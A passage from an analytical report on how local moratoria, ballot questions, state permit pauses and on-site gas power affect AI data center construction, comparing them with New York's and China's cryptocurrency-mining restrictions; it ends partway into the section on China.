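Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, or 22 percent. Miklian's totals imply that they cancelled 71 of the other 788, or 9 percent. At first this looks like better evidence that restrictions work than the construction figures, especially since developers had less time to cancel the restricted projects.

The order of events weakens the evidence that restrictions cause cancellations. The restriction came first in only eight of the 24 cases. In six, both came in the same month, and the records don't show which was first. In the other ten, the developer cancelled before the local government acted. Some developers may have given up earlier than recorded, because nine of the cancellation dates are only the dates of reports that mentioned the cancellations. If only the eight clear cases count, about 7 percent of restricted projects were cancelled after a restriction,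 which is no higher than the cancellation rate elsewhere.

That may be too strict, since a developer who sees a council preparing a moratorium may leave before the vote. If the council still adopts the moratorium, with future applicants in mind, then opposition stopped the project even though the restriction came afterward. Other developers cancel because they can't get financing or a grid connection, and Miklian's dates don't show which developers left for those reasons and which left because of opposition.

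### The November ballot questions

Voters have backed restrictions more consistently than councils have. Miklian found 42 data center questions on the ballot on November 3, 2026, in 39 places across eight states. The restrictive side won all of them, with at least 60 percent of the vote each time and a median of 77 percent. Stanciuc counted 41 questions and one win for a data center, so the two lists must differ in what they include or how they classify results.

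People in Republican areas voted much like those in Democratic ones. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote in 2024, 80 percent of voters chose the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65 percent, 82 percent did.

Ten of the 42 ballot questions were advisory. Of the 32 binding ones, 26 created prohibitions, moratoria or conditions for developers, and their effect on construction will depend on who applies to build later. In the other six, voters refused a particular permission or arrangement, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Opponents are probably better organized in places that hold these votes than in most others. But voters also rejected seven advisory questions that asked them to endorse development.

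### Four states

State officials can close many counties at once. Four states tried in 2026, using quite different legal powers.

| State | Action | What it covers | What it spares | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | LD 307, a bill passed in April | Data centers of 20 MW or more, until November 2027 | Smaller sites | Vetoed; no pause |
| New York | Executive order, July 14 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Local permits and applications complete before the order | In force; broader bill heading to the governor |
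| Texas | Governor's letters, August 3 and September 21 | New connections to the main grid, then environmental permits | Connections already approved | Permit work resumed; grid audit due this month |
| Oregon | Governor's directives, September 8 and October 9 | State land, then air and water permits | Local permits | In force until July 2027; facing a court challenge |

Maine's bill would have had the firmest legal basis, because a statute binds both state agencies and local governments. Governor Janet Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the paper-mill project in the town of Jay.

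**New York.** After Maine's veto, New York legislators had a chance to pass the first statewide moratorium on data centers. *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (WXXI News, 2026) reported in early June that Senator Kristen Gonzalez of Queens argued it was "reasonable to have a pause". Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that she was not considering "a flat-out moratorium", according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). Two months later she ordered one, and by October it was central to her reelection campaign.

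Her order relies on the state's environmental review law. The Department of Public Service must write a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of how data centers as a class affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Until the department finishes, the state's environmental regulator must put applications from large data centers on hold, including pending ones it had not declared complete before July 14. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order also bars environmental reviews of individual projects for now, so developers can't use the wait to get their own reviews done. New York used a similar method on cryptocurrency mining in 2022.

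The order sets no end date for the pause, but Anderson Kill, a law firm, reads it as requiring the final impact statement within 12 months. The pause could last longer, because it ends only when the department submits the statement and its findings, and departments are sometimes late. In Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell, said that getting the data for the study would be "the hardest part", since figures for individual sites are often unavailable.

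The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's own research computing project. Projects that need only routine state sign-offs, such as a registration or coverage under an existing general permit, can also continue, according to Davis Polk (2026). A 49 MW building might qualify this way, but it would be much harder for a frontier campus with hundreds of diesel generators.

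Nobody knows exactly how much capacity New York has stopped. The grid queue's nearly 12 GW of requests is an upper limit, because it includes projects under 50 MW and projects that might never have gone ahead. Hochul has cited 30 pending applications. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) identifies a disputed 500 MW data center, the same size as our hypothetical campus, as one of the larger projects likely to be affected.

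The legislature's bill, which passed on June 4, is broader. According to DLA Piper, it counts sites of 20 MW or more as large data centers and sets renewable energy and labor requirements for sites of 5 MW or more, but exempts projects whose builders have already started work. Six months later, the bill was only just on its way to Hochul's desk, and supporters rallied on December 2 to urge her to sign it (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

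Texas Governor Greg Abbott's halt to grid connections affected far more capacity than New York's pause, though for a shorter time. His August 3 letter came days before ERCOT, the grid operator, was due to announce which projects qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group it would study and connect together. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that officials thought as much as 200 GW could qualify and that about 65 GW was most likely to be built by 2032. The lower figure is more than five times New York's whole queue.

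Texas Governor Greg Abbott's pause on data center approvals meant possible delays for about 300 large data centers, but it didn't cover many other projects (KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026)). The pause applied only to new grid connections, so builders could keep working at sites that already had one. Campuses that made all their own electricity didn't need a connection. Abbott partly closed that gap in September by pausing environmental permits until ERCOT and the state's water planning agency had finished their audits.

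It isn't obvious how long Texas regulators could have sustained the pause. Less than three weeks before the August letter, the chairman of the utility commission had asked the Legislature for more authority over the industry, as Cobler reported. But permit work resumed two weeks after Abbott lost the election, and ERCOT had never planned to tell the Batch Zero projects before spring 2027 how much power they would get. If grid approvals restart soon after the audit, the pause will have delayed those developers' paperwork by perhaps four or five months.

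Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa may go further, but the moratorium she proposed in August was also short. It would last until the Legislature reconvenes in January, about when she takes office. Legislators would probably decide on any longer pause.

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek started by telling state agencies on September 8 not to approve leases, easements or sales of state property for data centers until July 2027, according to *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027* (Porter, 2026). Her office later said that no agency was considering any such request, according to *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (The Corvallis Advocate, 2026).

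Her second step had much more effect. On October 9, she directed the Department of Environmental Quality to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers of any size until July. She also stopped cities and counties from changing their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) describes this as effectively pausing most data center development in the state. A very large Amazon data center in Boardman may have to wait because it still needs an air permit.

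Kotek has repeatedly said she can't order a statewide moratorium without the legislature, but opponents of the pause argue that she has done so anyway. The city of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a court on November 11 to make the department process permits again. They say Kotek changed no rules, so the department must still judge each application on its merits. OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reports that the department is still working on draft permits and stops only when they are ready for public comment. For an application that needed months of drafting anyway, the delay could be much shorter than nine months.

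In all three states with a pause, officials stopped giving approvals but didn't order any builder to stop work. The pauses won't affect the supply of computing power until the delayed campuses would have opened, which in most cases is a year or more from now.

### Where a refused project goes

Miklian didn't track where developers went next, so the evidence on relocation consists mostly of individual cases. In October 2025, a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, after the mayor warned that the council would vote it down. The search for land then moved to rural Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. Critics of local bans predict this outcome, in which one town keeps its land as it was and the dispute moves to a place with fewer residents to object.

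Memphis is a less clear-cut example because the city never banned data centers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met strong opposition there over the gas turbines at its Colossus data center. It then bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second Memphis site, and later announced a data center in Southaven as well. The Southaven sites fall under different regulators, and xAI kept everything it had built in Tennessee.

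Those cases support Schrager's view that some other state will always build what the first one refuses, but the Texas pause weakens it. Texas had been on course to overtake Virginia as the world's largest data center market. From October 9 until about the middle of November, New York, Texas and Oregon were all holding back environmental permits for data centers. A developer planning to move can no longer assume that a state that permits data centers today will still do so when the developer's application is ready.

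A developer who left New York for Texas in July would still have faced a long wait, joining a queue of 474 GW behind companies that had spent years on their applications.

Restrictions may also spread to the places where a developer would look next. Linn County, Iowa, paused new data center applications in the summer of 2026, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another county, did the same. Waterloo residents had learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian found weak evidence of a wider pattern. In an ordinary month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. When a neighboring county that shared an opposition group had adopted one in the previous three months, the rate was five in 54. But five cases are very few, and the interval around the adjusted estimate again includes zero.

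About 86 percent of counties have no restriction on record, and some local governments are eager for data centers. Umatilla County is in court because it wants more of them, and it says the pause threatens over $1.2 billion in investment under negotiation. A developer can probably always find an eager county, but finding one that can also supply several hundred megawatts within a couple of years was hard before August, and the pauses have made it harder.

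### Counting what opponents have stopped

Published totals of cancelled projects are easy to misread because they measure different things. Heatmap counted 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have drawn 4.7 GW, less than the 6.4 GW planned for the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas alone.

Data Center Watch counts the dollar value of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It reported $64 billion from May 2024 to March 2025, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed, and another $98 billion over the following three months. These totals include a project's full announced price even if an extra hearing delayed it by only a few months, and developers have reasons to announce large numbers. Miklian's count of 95 cancellations out of 898 projects includes projects that failed for any reason, not only local opposition.

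None of these totals measures the capacity that was never built anywhere, or was built much later, which is the figure someone trying to slow AI would need. They count a project like the one in Matthews as a cancellation even after the developer moves to Stokes County.

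## Whether on-site gas turbines get around the opposition

A developer who can't get power from the grid can build a private power plant. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs a company called Cleanview that tracks power and data center projects, counts 59 American data centers that plan to do this, with about 90 GW of generation in total. Only about 2 GW of that was running by mid-2026. But if the rest gets built, blocking grid connections will mostly change where data centers get their electricity.

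### How a private power plant works

A pipeline brings natural gas to the site, where turbines or piston engines burn it to drive generators. Many of the turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity, and produce 30 to 115 MW each. The piston engines resemble those in trucks and ships and produce 0.5 to 20 MW each. A few developers instead use fuel cells, which convert the gas into electricity chemically, without burning it.

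A data center off the grid needs spare generators because it can't draw on other power plants when one of its own generators fails. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) uses the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of generation. At that ratio, our 500 MW campus would need 600 MW, or about 140 engines of the type OpenAI is using in Shackelford County, Texas. Losing one of those engines would hardly matter, but losing a 400 MW turbine would shut down most of the campus.

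The plant also needs batteries. During training, thousands of chips start and stop together, so power demand jumps faster than a turbine can follow. At xAI's first Memphis data center, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings.

Many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep the gas plant as a backup. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gas generators for its first five years. The local utility will then probably seek approval to connect the generators to its system.

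Private plants suit training better than deployment. After a power failure, a company can restart a training run from the last saved copy of the model, whereas an outage during deployment cuts off customers' service. This works against AI-risk advocates, who mostly want to slow training.

### Which refusals remain

On-site gas turbines mainly let a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts that wait at three to seven years, compared with one or two years to build the data center itself. If there is no utility contract, the state's utility commission also usually has nothing to reject. Ohio has made approval even easier with a 45-day process for on-site plants that requires no public notice or hearing.

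The developer still needs zoning approval, now for a power plant as well as a data center, and it also needs a gas pipeline. In Texas, a company building a private gas line can't force landowners to sell, so a single landowner who refuses can make the company change the route.

The air permit is often the hardest approval to get. Regulators add up what the plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. If the total reaches 250 tons of any one pollutant, most gas plants face a full federal review, with air modeling, the best available pollution controls and public comment. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with fairly good controls would reach 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, at about 259 MW. Our campus would be well over that. The threshold is much lower in places with dirty air, such as 25 tons around Dallas and Houston.

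In November 2025, the developers of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, applied for two separate gas plants, each with emissions capped just below the 250-ton limit. State officials said a cap of 248.9 tons was too close to the limit to enforce, so the developers lowered both caps to 245. After the state received 7,155 public comments and agreed to a hearing, the developers withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxides. In August 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court froze the permit process for the fuel-cell plan.

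Jupiter's pipeline is also late. It was due in August 2026, but the pipeline company now says February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028.

Permitting can also be quick. One Texas developer paid a $900 fee and received authorization for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran turbines before it had permits for them, first in Tennessee and then in Mississippi. It brought gas generators to Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, in June 2024 and had the first chips running by early September. At the peak it had 35 turbines with a capacity of more than 420 MW. That count comes from its opponents' appeal, as quoted in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned guide to the case documents.

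The county health department reasoned that temporary turbines were "nonroad engines", a category of portable equipment that doesn't need a local air permit. On July 2, 2025, it issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local environmental group appealed. In December, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal, accepting xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone. The board didn't decide whether xAI had needed permits for them.

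By then xAI had started again at the former Southaven power plant, which a subsidiary bought in July 2025 to supply Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. On July 29, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would not need permits if each stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months.

The first three turbines arrived on August 1. There were 18 by the end of October and at least 27 by January 3, 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which relies on aerial photographs and emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator. The turbines stood on concrete pads, which the NAACP took as a sign that the site was meant to last.

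On January 15, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule confirming that its emission standards cover large gas turbines even when they are portable, which undercut the nonroad argument. Nearly two weeks later, a drone filmed unpermitted turbines still running in Southaven, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

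On March 10, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP and two other groups appealed on April 9 (NAACP, 2026), and five days later the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the 27 turbines already there.

xAI kept adding turbines. It had 46 temporary ones by early May, according to the regulator's count in Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines*. By mid-July, regulators' emails put the number at 59, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported. At the end of that month, the company, by then part of SpaceX, agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut off 11 by August 31, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary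 turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026).

Although the EPA's rule had helped the NAACP's case, the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit. xAI, which makes the Grok model, backed the government in a federal appeals court in October, arguing that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but not end it (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later, the department filed a new complaint, again claiming the right to stop the suit.

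On October 30, Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's advice to xAI didn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Neither October ruling ordered xAI to turn off any turbines. The permanent plant should be ready early in 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News, so xAI may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time a court decides whether they were legal.

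The Memphis city council acted late and cautiously, choosing a short pause on data centers over a one-year moratorium (BDCnetwork, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, November 2, 2026). Days earlier, Elon Musk had announced two more data centers in Southaven, where the Memphis pause doesn't apply (Harress, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, 2026).

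Other companies may find this harder to copy because the EPA's rule makes it difficult to run large turbines without permits. Smaller portable engines can still qualify as nonroad if companies move them off the site within 12 months. But the turbines gave xAI power without a long wait for the grid. Thomas estimates that a data center like Colossus 1 would have had to wait until 2031 for a grid connection in Virginia.

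### How much is running, and for whom

xAI had about three-quarters of the on-site capacity operating at American data centers in mid-2026. Most of the leading AI companies have similar plans, as these figures from Thomas and Holbrook and colleagues show.

| Company | Campus | On-site power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis and Southaven | 1,498 MW of turbines | Running |
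| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | About 1 GW, mostly turbines | 360 MW running |
| OpenAI | Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.58 GW of engines | About to start in September |
| OpenAI | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Waiting for permit and pipeline |
| Anthropic | Main Texas campus | Over 1.5 GW | Planned |
| Google | Goodnight, Texas | 933 MW of turbines | Planned for 2027 |
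| Meta | New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW of gas generation | Under construction in the spring |

About 60 percent of the 90 GW that Thomas counts is announcements and early plans, and another 36 percent has permits but construction hasn't started. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic. They track 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. But some speculators order turbines without having a site for them.

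Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, the estimate ranges from 5 GW, if permit problems like Jupiter's are common, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed customer meets its schedule.

Equipment is scarce as well. Some buyers of the largest and most efficient turbines must wait until the early 2030s, so developers buy whatever is available. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. One buyer of a resold place in a manufacturer's queue paid 46 percent more than the original price, with all costs included.

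The turbine shortage may ease. The investment bank Jefferies expects the world's yearly supply of gas turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80 percent by 2030, to over 125 GW, according to Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself?*. About 46 GW of that would come from companies that make on-site equipment for data centers.

Opponents can make the shortage worse for a project by forcing it to use cleaner equipment, such as fuel cells. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the fuel-cell orders, was making about 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 GW a year by December, which is less than Jupiter alone needs.

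### Why builders pay for speed

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, because small units burn more gas for the same electricity and the owner has to buy spare units. Suppose it costs an extra $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that one megawatt supplies in an hour. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million MWh, so the extra cost is about $438 million a year.

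The computers cost far more. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in Vineland, New Jersey. At that rate, a gigawatt would rent for $11.6 billion a year. The rent also has to cover Nebius's running costs and profit, so it is only a rough guide to the yearly cost of AI hardware. The extra $438 million is less than 4 percent of that rent.

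The power plant costs around $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, about five months' rent at the price Microsoft is paying. Holbrook and colleagues say an AI company could earn that back in 20 days, because a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who use its models. That revenue is almost nine times Microsoft's rent, and a gigawatt used for training brings in nothing right away. But even at Microsoft's price, the plant looks like a good investment if it lets a campus open a year or more before a grid connection would.

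Fines may not change the calculation much. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. After allowing for spares, those turbines could power roughly 400 MW of computing, which would rent for nearly $13 million a day at Microsoft's price.

Delay hurts developers much more than added expense does. Another $50 per MWh in fees or pollution controls would cost a developer two more weeks of rent each year, while a permit that comes six months late costs 26 weeks. In Vineland, for example, seven of the nine stages of computing that Nebius had promised Microsoft depended on a gas plant that couldn't get its air permit, and Nebius has since switched to fuel cells.

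### What happens to the opposition

Most of the ratepayers' complaint doesn't apply to a campus that never connects to the grid. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has argued that xAI's investment will keep other customers' rates from rising. But the questions about who pays come back if the campus connects later.

A data center can also buy its power from an existing plant next door, which leaves less electricity for other customers. Texas regulators approved such a deal in May 2026 between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. They required the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes whenever the grid operator asks.

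For climate campaigners, on-site power is worse than grid power. Rabobank says gas accounts for more than 80 percent of the planned on-site capacity, and some developers accept engines that are 30 percent less efficient because they arrive sooner. Even fuel cells produce carbon dioxide. Companies often promise clean power for later, but Thomas found that they almost always build gas first.

With on-site turbines, the neighbors get a power plant as well as a data center. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the level that triggers a full federal review. An NAACP member who lives less than a mile away told the court that she wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

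So on-site power tends to split the coalition. AI-risk advocates would have fewer allies at the utility commission and more at the air permit hearing.

A pause on grid connections is a weak way to slow frontier AI. Governor Abbott's August pause in Texas didn't apply to campuses that generated all their own power, and many of the largest projects had already given up on waiting for the grid. His September pause on environmental permits threatened those campuses more. In early September, the Nexus Hubbard campus was still waiting for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generation, so the pause may well have delayed it by several weeks. New York paused environmental permits from the start, and had already restricted on-site fossil power for cryptocurrency miners in 2022.

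## What bans on cryptocurrency mining showed

China banned all cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and New York restricted it in 2022. Both governments were trying to limit a kind of computing that uses a lot of power. Their measures are old enough to have results, while the data center pauses have lasted only months.

### How mining compares with AI computing

In proof-of-work mining, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a cryptocurrency's public ledger and receives new coins. The puzzle gets harder as more computers join, so miners must keep adding machines and using more electricity to earn the same amount.

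A large cryptocurrency mine looks much like a data center. Scott describes both as large buildings full of server racks, with heavy electrical equipment and cooling systems. The products of both travel over the internet, so owners can put either one wherever power is cheap and available.

A ban on bitcoin mining should be easier to escape than a ban on AI data centers, because mining is much easier to move. A mining machine does only one kind of calculation, and it works alone, exchanging tiny messages with the rest of the network. An owner can put a few hundred of them in a shipping container beside a power plant, or split a mine between two states, and lose almost nothing. Frontier training needs thousands of far more expensive chips connected by fast cables in one place.

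### What New York's law covered

Governor Hochul signed the mining law on November 22, 2022. For two years, it barred the state's environmental regulator from issuing new air permits to certain power plants. The text printed by the New York State Assembly (2021) covers plants of any size that burn a carbon-based fuel and supply at least some of their electricity behind the meter to proof-of-work miners.

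The regulator could still renew an existing plant's permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The law also applied only to applications filed after it took effect.

If a company had wanted to reopen a closed gas plant in 2023 and run 80 MW of mining machines beside it, the state would have had to refuse the air permit. The law would not have applied if the company had put the same machines in a warehouse and bought 80 MW from the local utility, or if the computers beside the gas plant had been training an AI model.

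So the law restricted only one way of powering one kind of computing. It did not restrict miners who used the grid, although ratepayers had the most reason to complain about them. *Krueger, Kelles Introduce Legislation to Establish Cryptocurrency Mining Excise Tax*, a later New York State Assembly announcement by two legislators, cites an estimate that mining adds $79 million a year to households' electricity bills in the state and $165 million to small businesses' bills.

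But the law did cover private power plants, which a pause on grid connections, like the one in Texas, misses. It also shows that a legislature can tell an air regulator to treat a power plant differently because of what its electricity is used to compute, which an agency generally can't do on its own. AI-risk advocates could ask for a similar law on gas plants that supply frontier training, though it would be harder to write. Proof-of-work is a specific method that the law defines in one sentence. Training a frontier model uses much the same chips and buildings as other AI work, so a regulator would have to rely on what the company said it was doing.

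### Greenidge

The best-known mine of this kind in New York is Greenidge, a gas-fired plant of about 107 MW at Dresden, on Seneca Lake. The private equity firm Atlas Holdings bought it in 2014 and started mining there in 2019. Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian, a local environmental group, says the owners first promised to run it only about 6 percent of the year, when electricity demand was high. Instead it ran around the clock to power the mining. In 2021 the company told investors it would use at least 500 MW for mining by 2025, at Dresden and elsewhere, according to New York Focus' *A New Threat to New York’s Clean Energy Goals* (2021).

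Greenidge had applied to renew its air permit before the 2022 law, so the halt never applied to it. In June 2022, nearly five months before Hochul signed the halt, the regulator used a different law to refuse the renewal because mining at the plant was inconsistent with New York's climate goals (Earthjustice's *New York State Denies Air Pollution Permit*). An administrative law judge agreed in September 2023, and the regulator refused again in May 2024.

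The plant kept running throughout because state law let Greenidge operate on its expired permit while it appealed. "It's a big loophole," Mandy DeRoche of Earthjustice told BTPM (2024), a public broadcaster in western New York.

On November 14, 2024, a state trial judge, Vincent Dinolfo, threw out the regulator's refusal to renew the permit. He ruled that the regulator had the power to deny the renewal but had used it in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, as The Energy Mag's *Court Sides with Greenidge, Invalidating DEC’s Denial of Bitcoin Mining Permit* (2024) reported. The regulator had to reconsider and justify its claim about the climate law.

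Greenidge and the DEC settled instead, a year later and a week before the new hearing. Under the terms reported in Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025), Greenidge would get its permit and cut its permitted greenhouse gas emissions by 44 percent by 2030, which meant cutting its actual emissions by 25 percent. If both figures describe the same limit, the plant had been emitting only about three-quarters of what it was allowed to, and part of the 44 percent was allowance it had never used. WRVO (2025) noted that the agreement didn't specify how the company would make the cuts. Environmental groups talked of suing, but the last appeal ended by agreement in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

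By then the mine was failing for reasons unrelated to permits. In the first half of 2026, Greenidge spent about $1.70 to mine each dollar's worth of bitcoin, up from 71 cents a year earlier. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reported that the company couldn't repay a $33.1 million loan due in October without new investors. In July the company renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and said it would develop AI data centers, possibly at Dresden.

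Mantius writes that access to the New York grid was part of what attracted the investors. The company had asked to draw 260 MW and already had approval for 60 MW. The Dresden site would buy electricity from the grid instead of selling to it. On December 3, Vulcan agreed to remove 17,090 mining machines from the site by late January to settle a dispute with a customer (Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026)). Those are probably most of the site's machines, since it had a little over 20,000 computers in July.

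Nobody has said publicly whether Hochul's 2026 pause on data center permits applies to the Dresden site. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the environmental regulator would not say, except that it had received no new application about the change of use. The order covers the "construction or expansion" of large data centers, which seems to include the planned conversion, but it would not delay Vulcan if the company can convert the site without a new state permit.

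After six years of local opposition, the gas plant is still running, the miners are leaving, and an AI data center may replace them. That is a poor result for the plant's neighbors, and for someone who wants to slow AI, it is worse than if the miners had stayed. Old mining sites have grid connections, which AI developers otherwise wait years for, so a pause that exempts existing sites may let developers use those sites to avoid the wait.

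### The study and the end of the halt

The 2022 law gave the regulator one year to finish a study of mining's effects on electricity, climate, water and health, with hearings in eight regions and 120 days for public comment. In February 2024, more than two months after the final study was due, the regulator was still taking comments on what the study should cover. It had not produced a draft when the halt expired on November 22, 2024.

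The draft came out in May 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the regulator found usable public information on only 11 mining operations and couldn't confirm that they used proof-of-work, because miners don't have to report their electricity use. It assumed that all 11 did and ran at full capacity, and estimated their emissions at three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The draft's policy options ranged from disclosure rules to a ban. In October 2025, Earthjustice and 27 other groups were still asking the regulator to finish the study, according to Reinvent Albany (2025).

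So the pause didn't achieve its supporters' goal of giving the state time to learn about the industry and write rules before more plants opened. In February 2025, three months after the pause lapsed, Anna Kelles, the law's main sponsor in the Assembly, introduced a bill to extend it. The bill went to committee.

It is hard to tell whether the halt prevented any mining. When Hochul signed it, several dozen mothballed power plants in the state could have become mines, but *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use* (2022) described new ones as highly unlikely with or without a moratorium, because the bitcoin market was so bad. By the time the halt expired, a bitcoin was worth about six times as much, so the halt may have prevented some mining in its second year. But a new gas-powered mine would also have had to satisfy the climate law that the state was using against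 Greenidge.

Mining grew at one exempt plant. In North Tonawanda, near Buffalo, the company Digihost bought a gas plant that had been running at no more than 4 percent of capacity. It began mining there in early 2023, a few months into the halt, and burned gas day and night. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) says Digihost told the state it planned to emit 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than twice the plant's total emissions over the previous seven years. In July 2024 the city adopted its own two-year moratorium on mining.

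Kelles and Senator Liz Krueger have since proposed taxing miners' electricity, at up to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the largest. They say big miners pay as little as 2 to 5 cents for power under special contracts, so the tax could at least double their power costs, and many mines would probably close. The same tax would hardly affect an AI company, because its electricity costs so little compared with its computers, so measures that drive out miners by making electricity expensive won't work on frontier AI.

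### The mining law and the 2026 order

People often cite the mining law as the model for Hochul's data center pause. Both pause environmental permits while the state does a study, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Mining law, 2022 | Data center order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of the legislature | Governor's executive order |
| Target | Fossil-fuel plants that supply miners on site | Large data centers, however powered |
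| Size threshold | None | 50 MW |
| Permits paused | Air permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Applications already filed | Exempt | Paused unless complete |
| Renewals | Refused if the mine would use more power | Not mentioned |
| End of the pause | After two years | When the state finishes its study |

The order is broader in the ways that matter most for AI. It covers grid-powered campuses if they need a state permit for something else, such as backup generators or work in wetlands. Kosek and Lee (2026) point out in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the regulator can make applicants state in writing whether a permit is for a data center, which makes it harder to get a data center approved under a vague description.

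New York's data-center permitting pause has a weaker legal basis than the mining halt. The mining halt was a statute, so only the legislature could have ended it early. The pause rests on an executive order, which a governor can withdraw at any time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists the governor's authority to suspend permit processing as one of several unsettled questions.

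The mining halt and the data center pause differ most in how they end. The mining halt expired on schedule without a study, but a late study would prolong the data center pause. The mining study took about 30 months to reach a draft. At that pace, the data center study would reach a draft in January 2029, and developers would have waited two and a half years instead of one.

That is probably too pessimistic. A different agency, the Department of Public Service, is doing this study, and it was already looking into large grid connections when Hochul gave the order. The department must hold a technical conference by the end of December 2026 and publish proposals by February 12, 2027. Developers waiting on billions of dollars of projects will also press the state much harder than the miners did. But the department faces the same lack of public data, and a late study would now benefit opponents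 who want a long pause.

### China's ban

China took much stronger action. On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining. Within weeks, provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Sichuan were closing mines, in some cases by telling power companies to cut off their electricity. In September, national agencies ordered local governments to phase out the remaining mines.

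The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, tracks each country's share of the world's bitcoin mining power.

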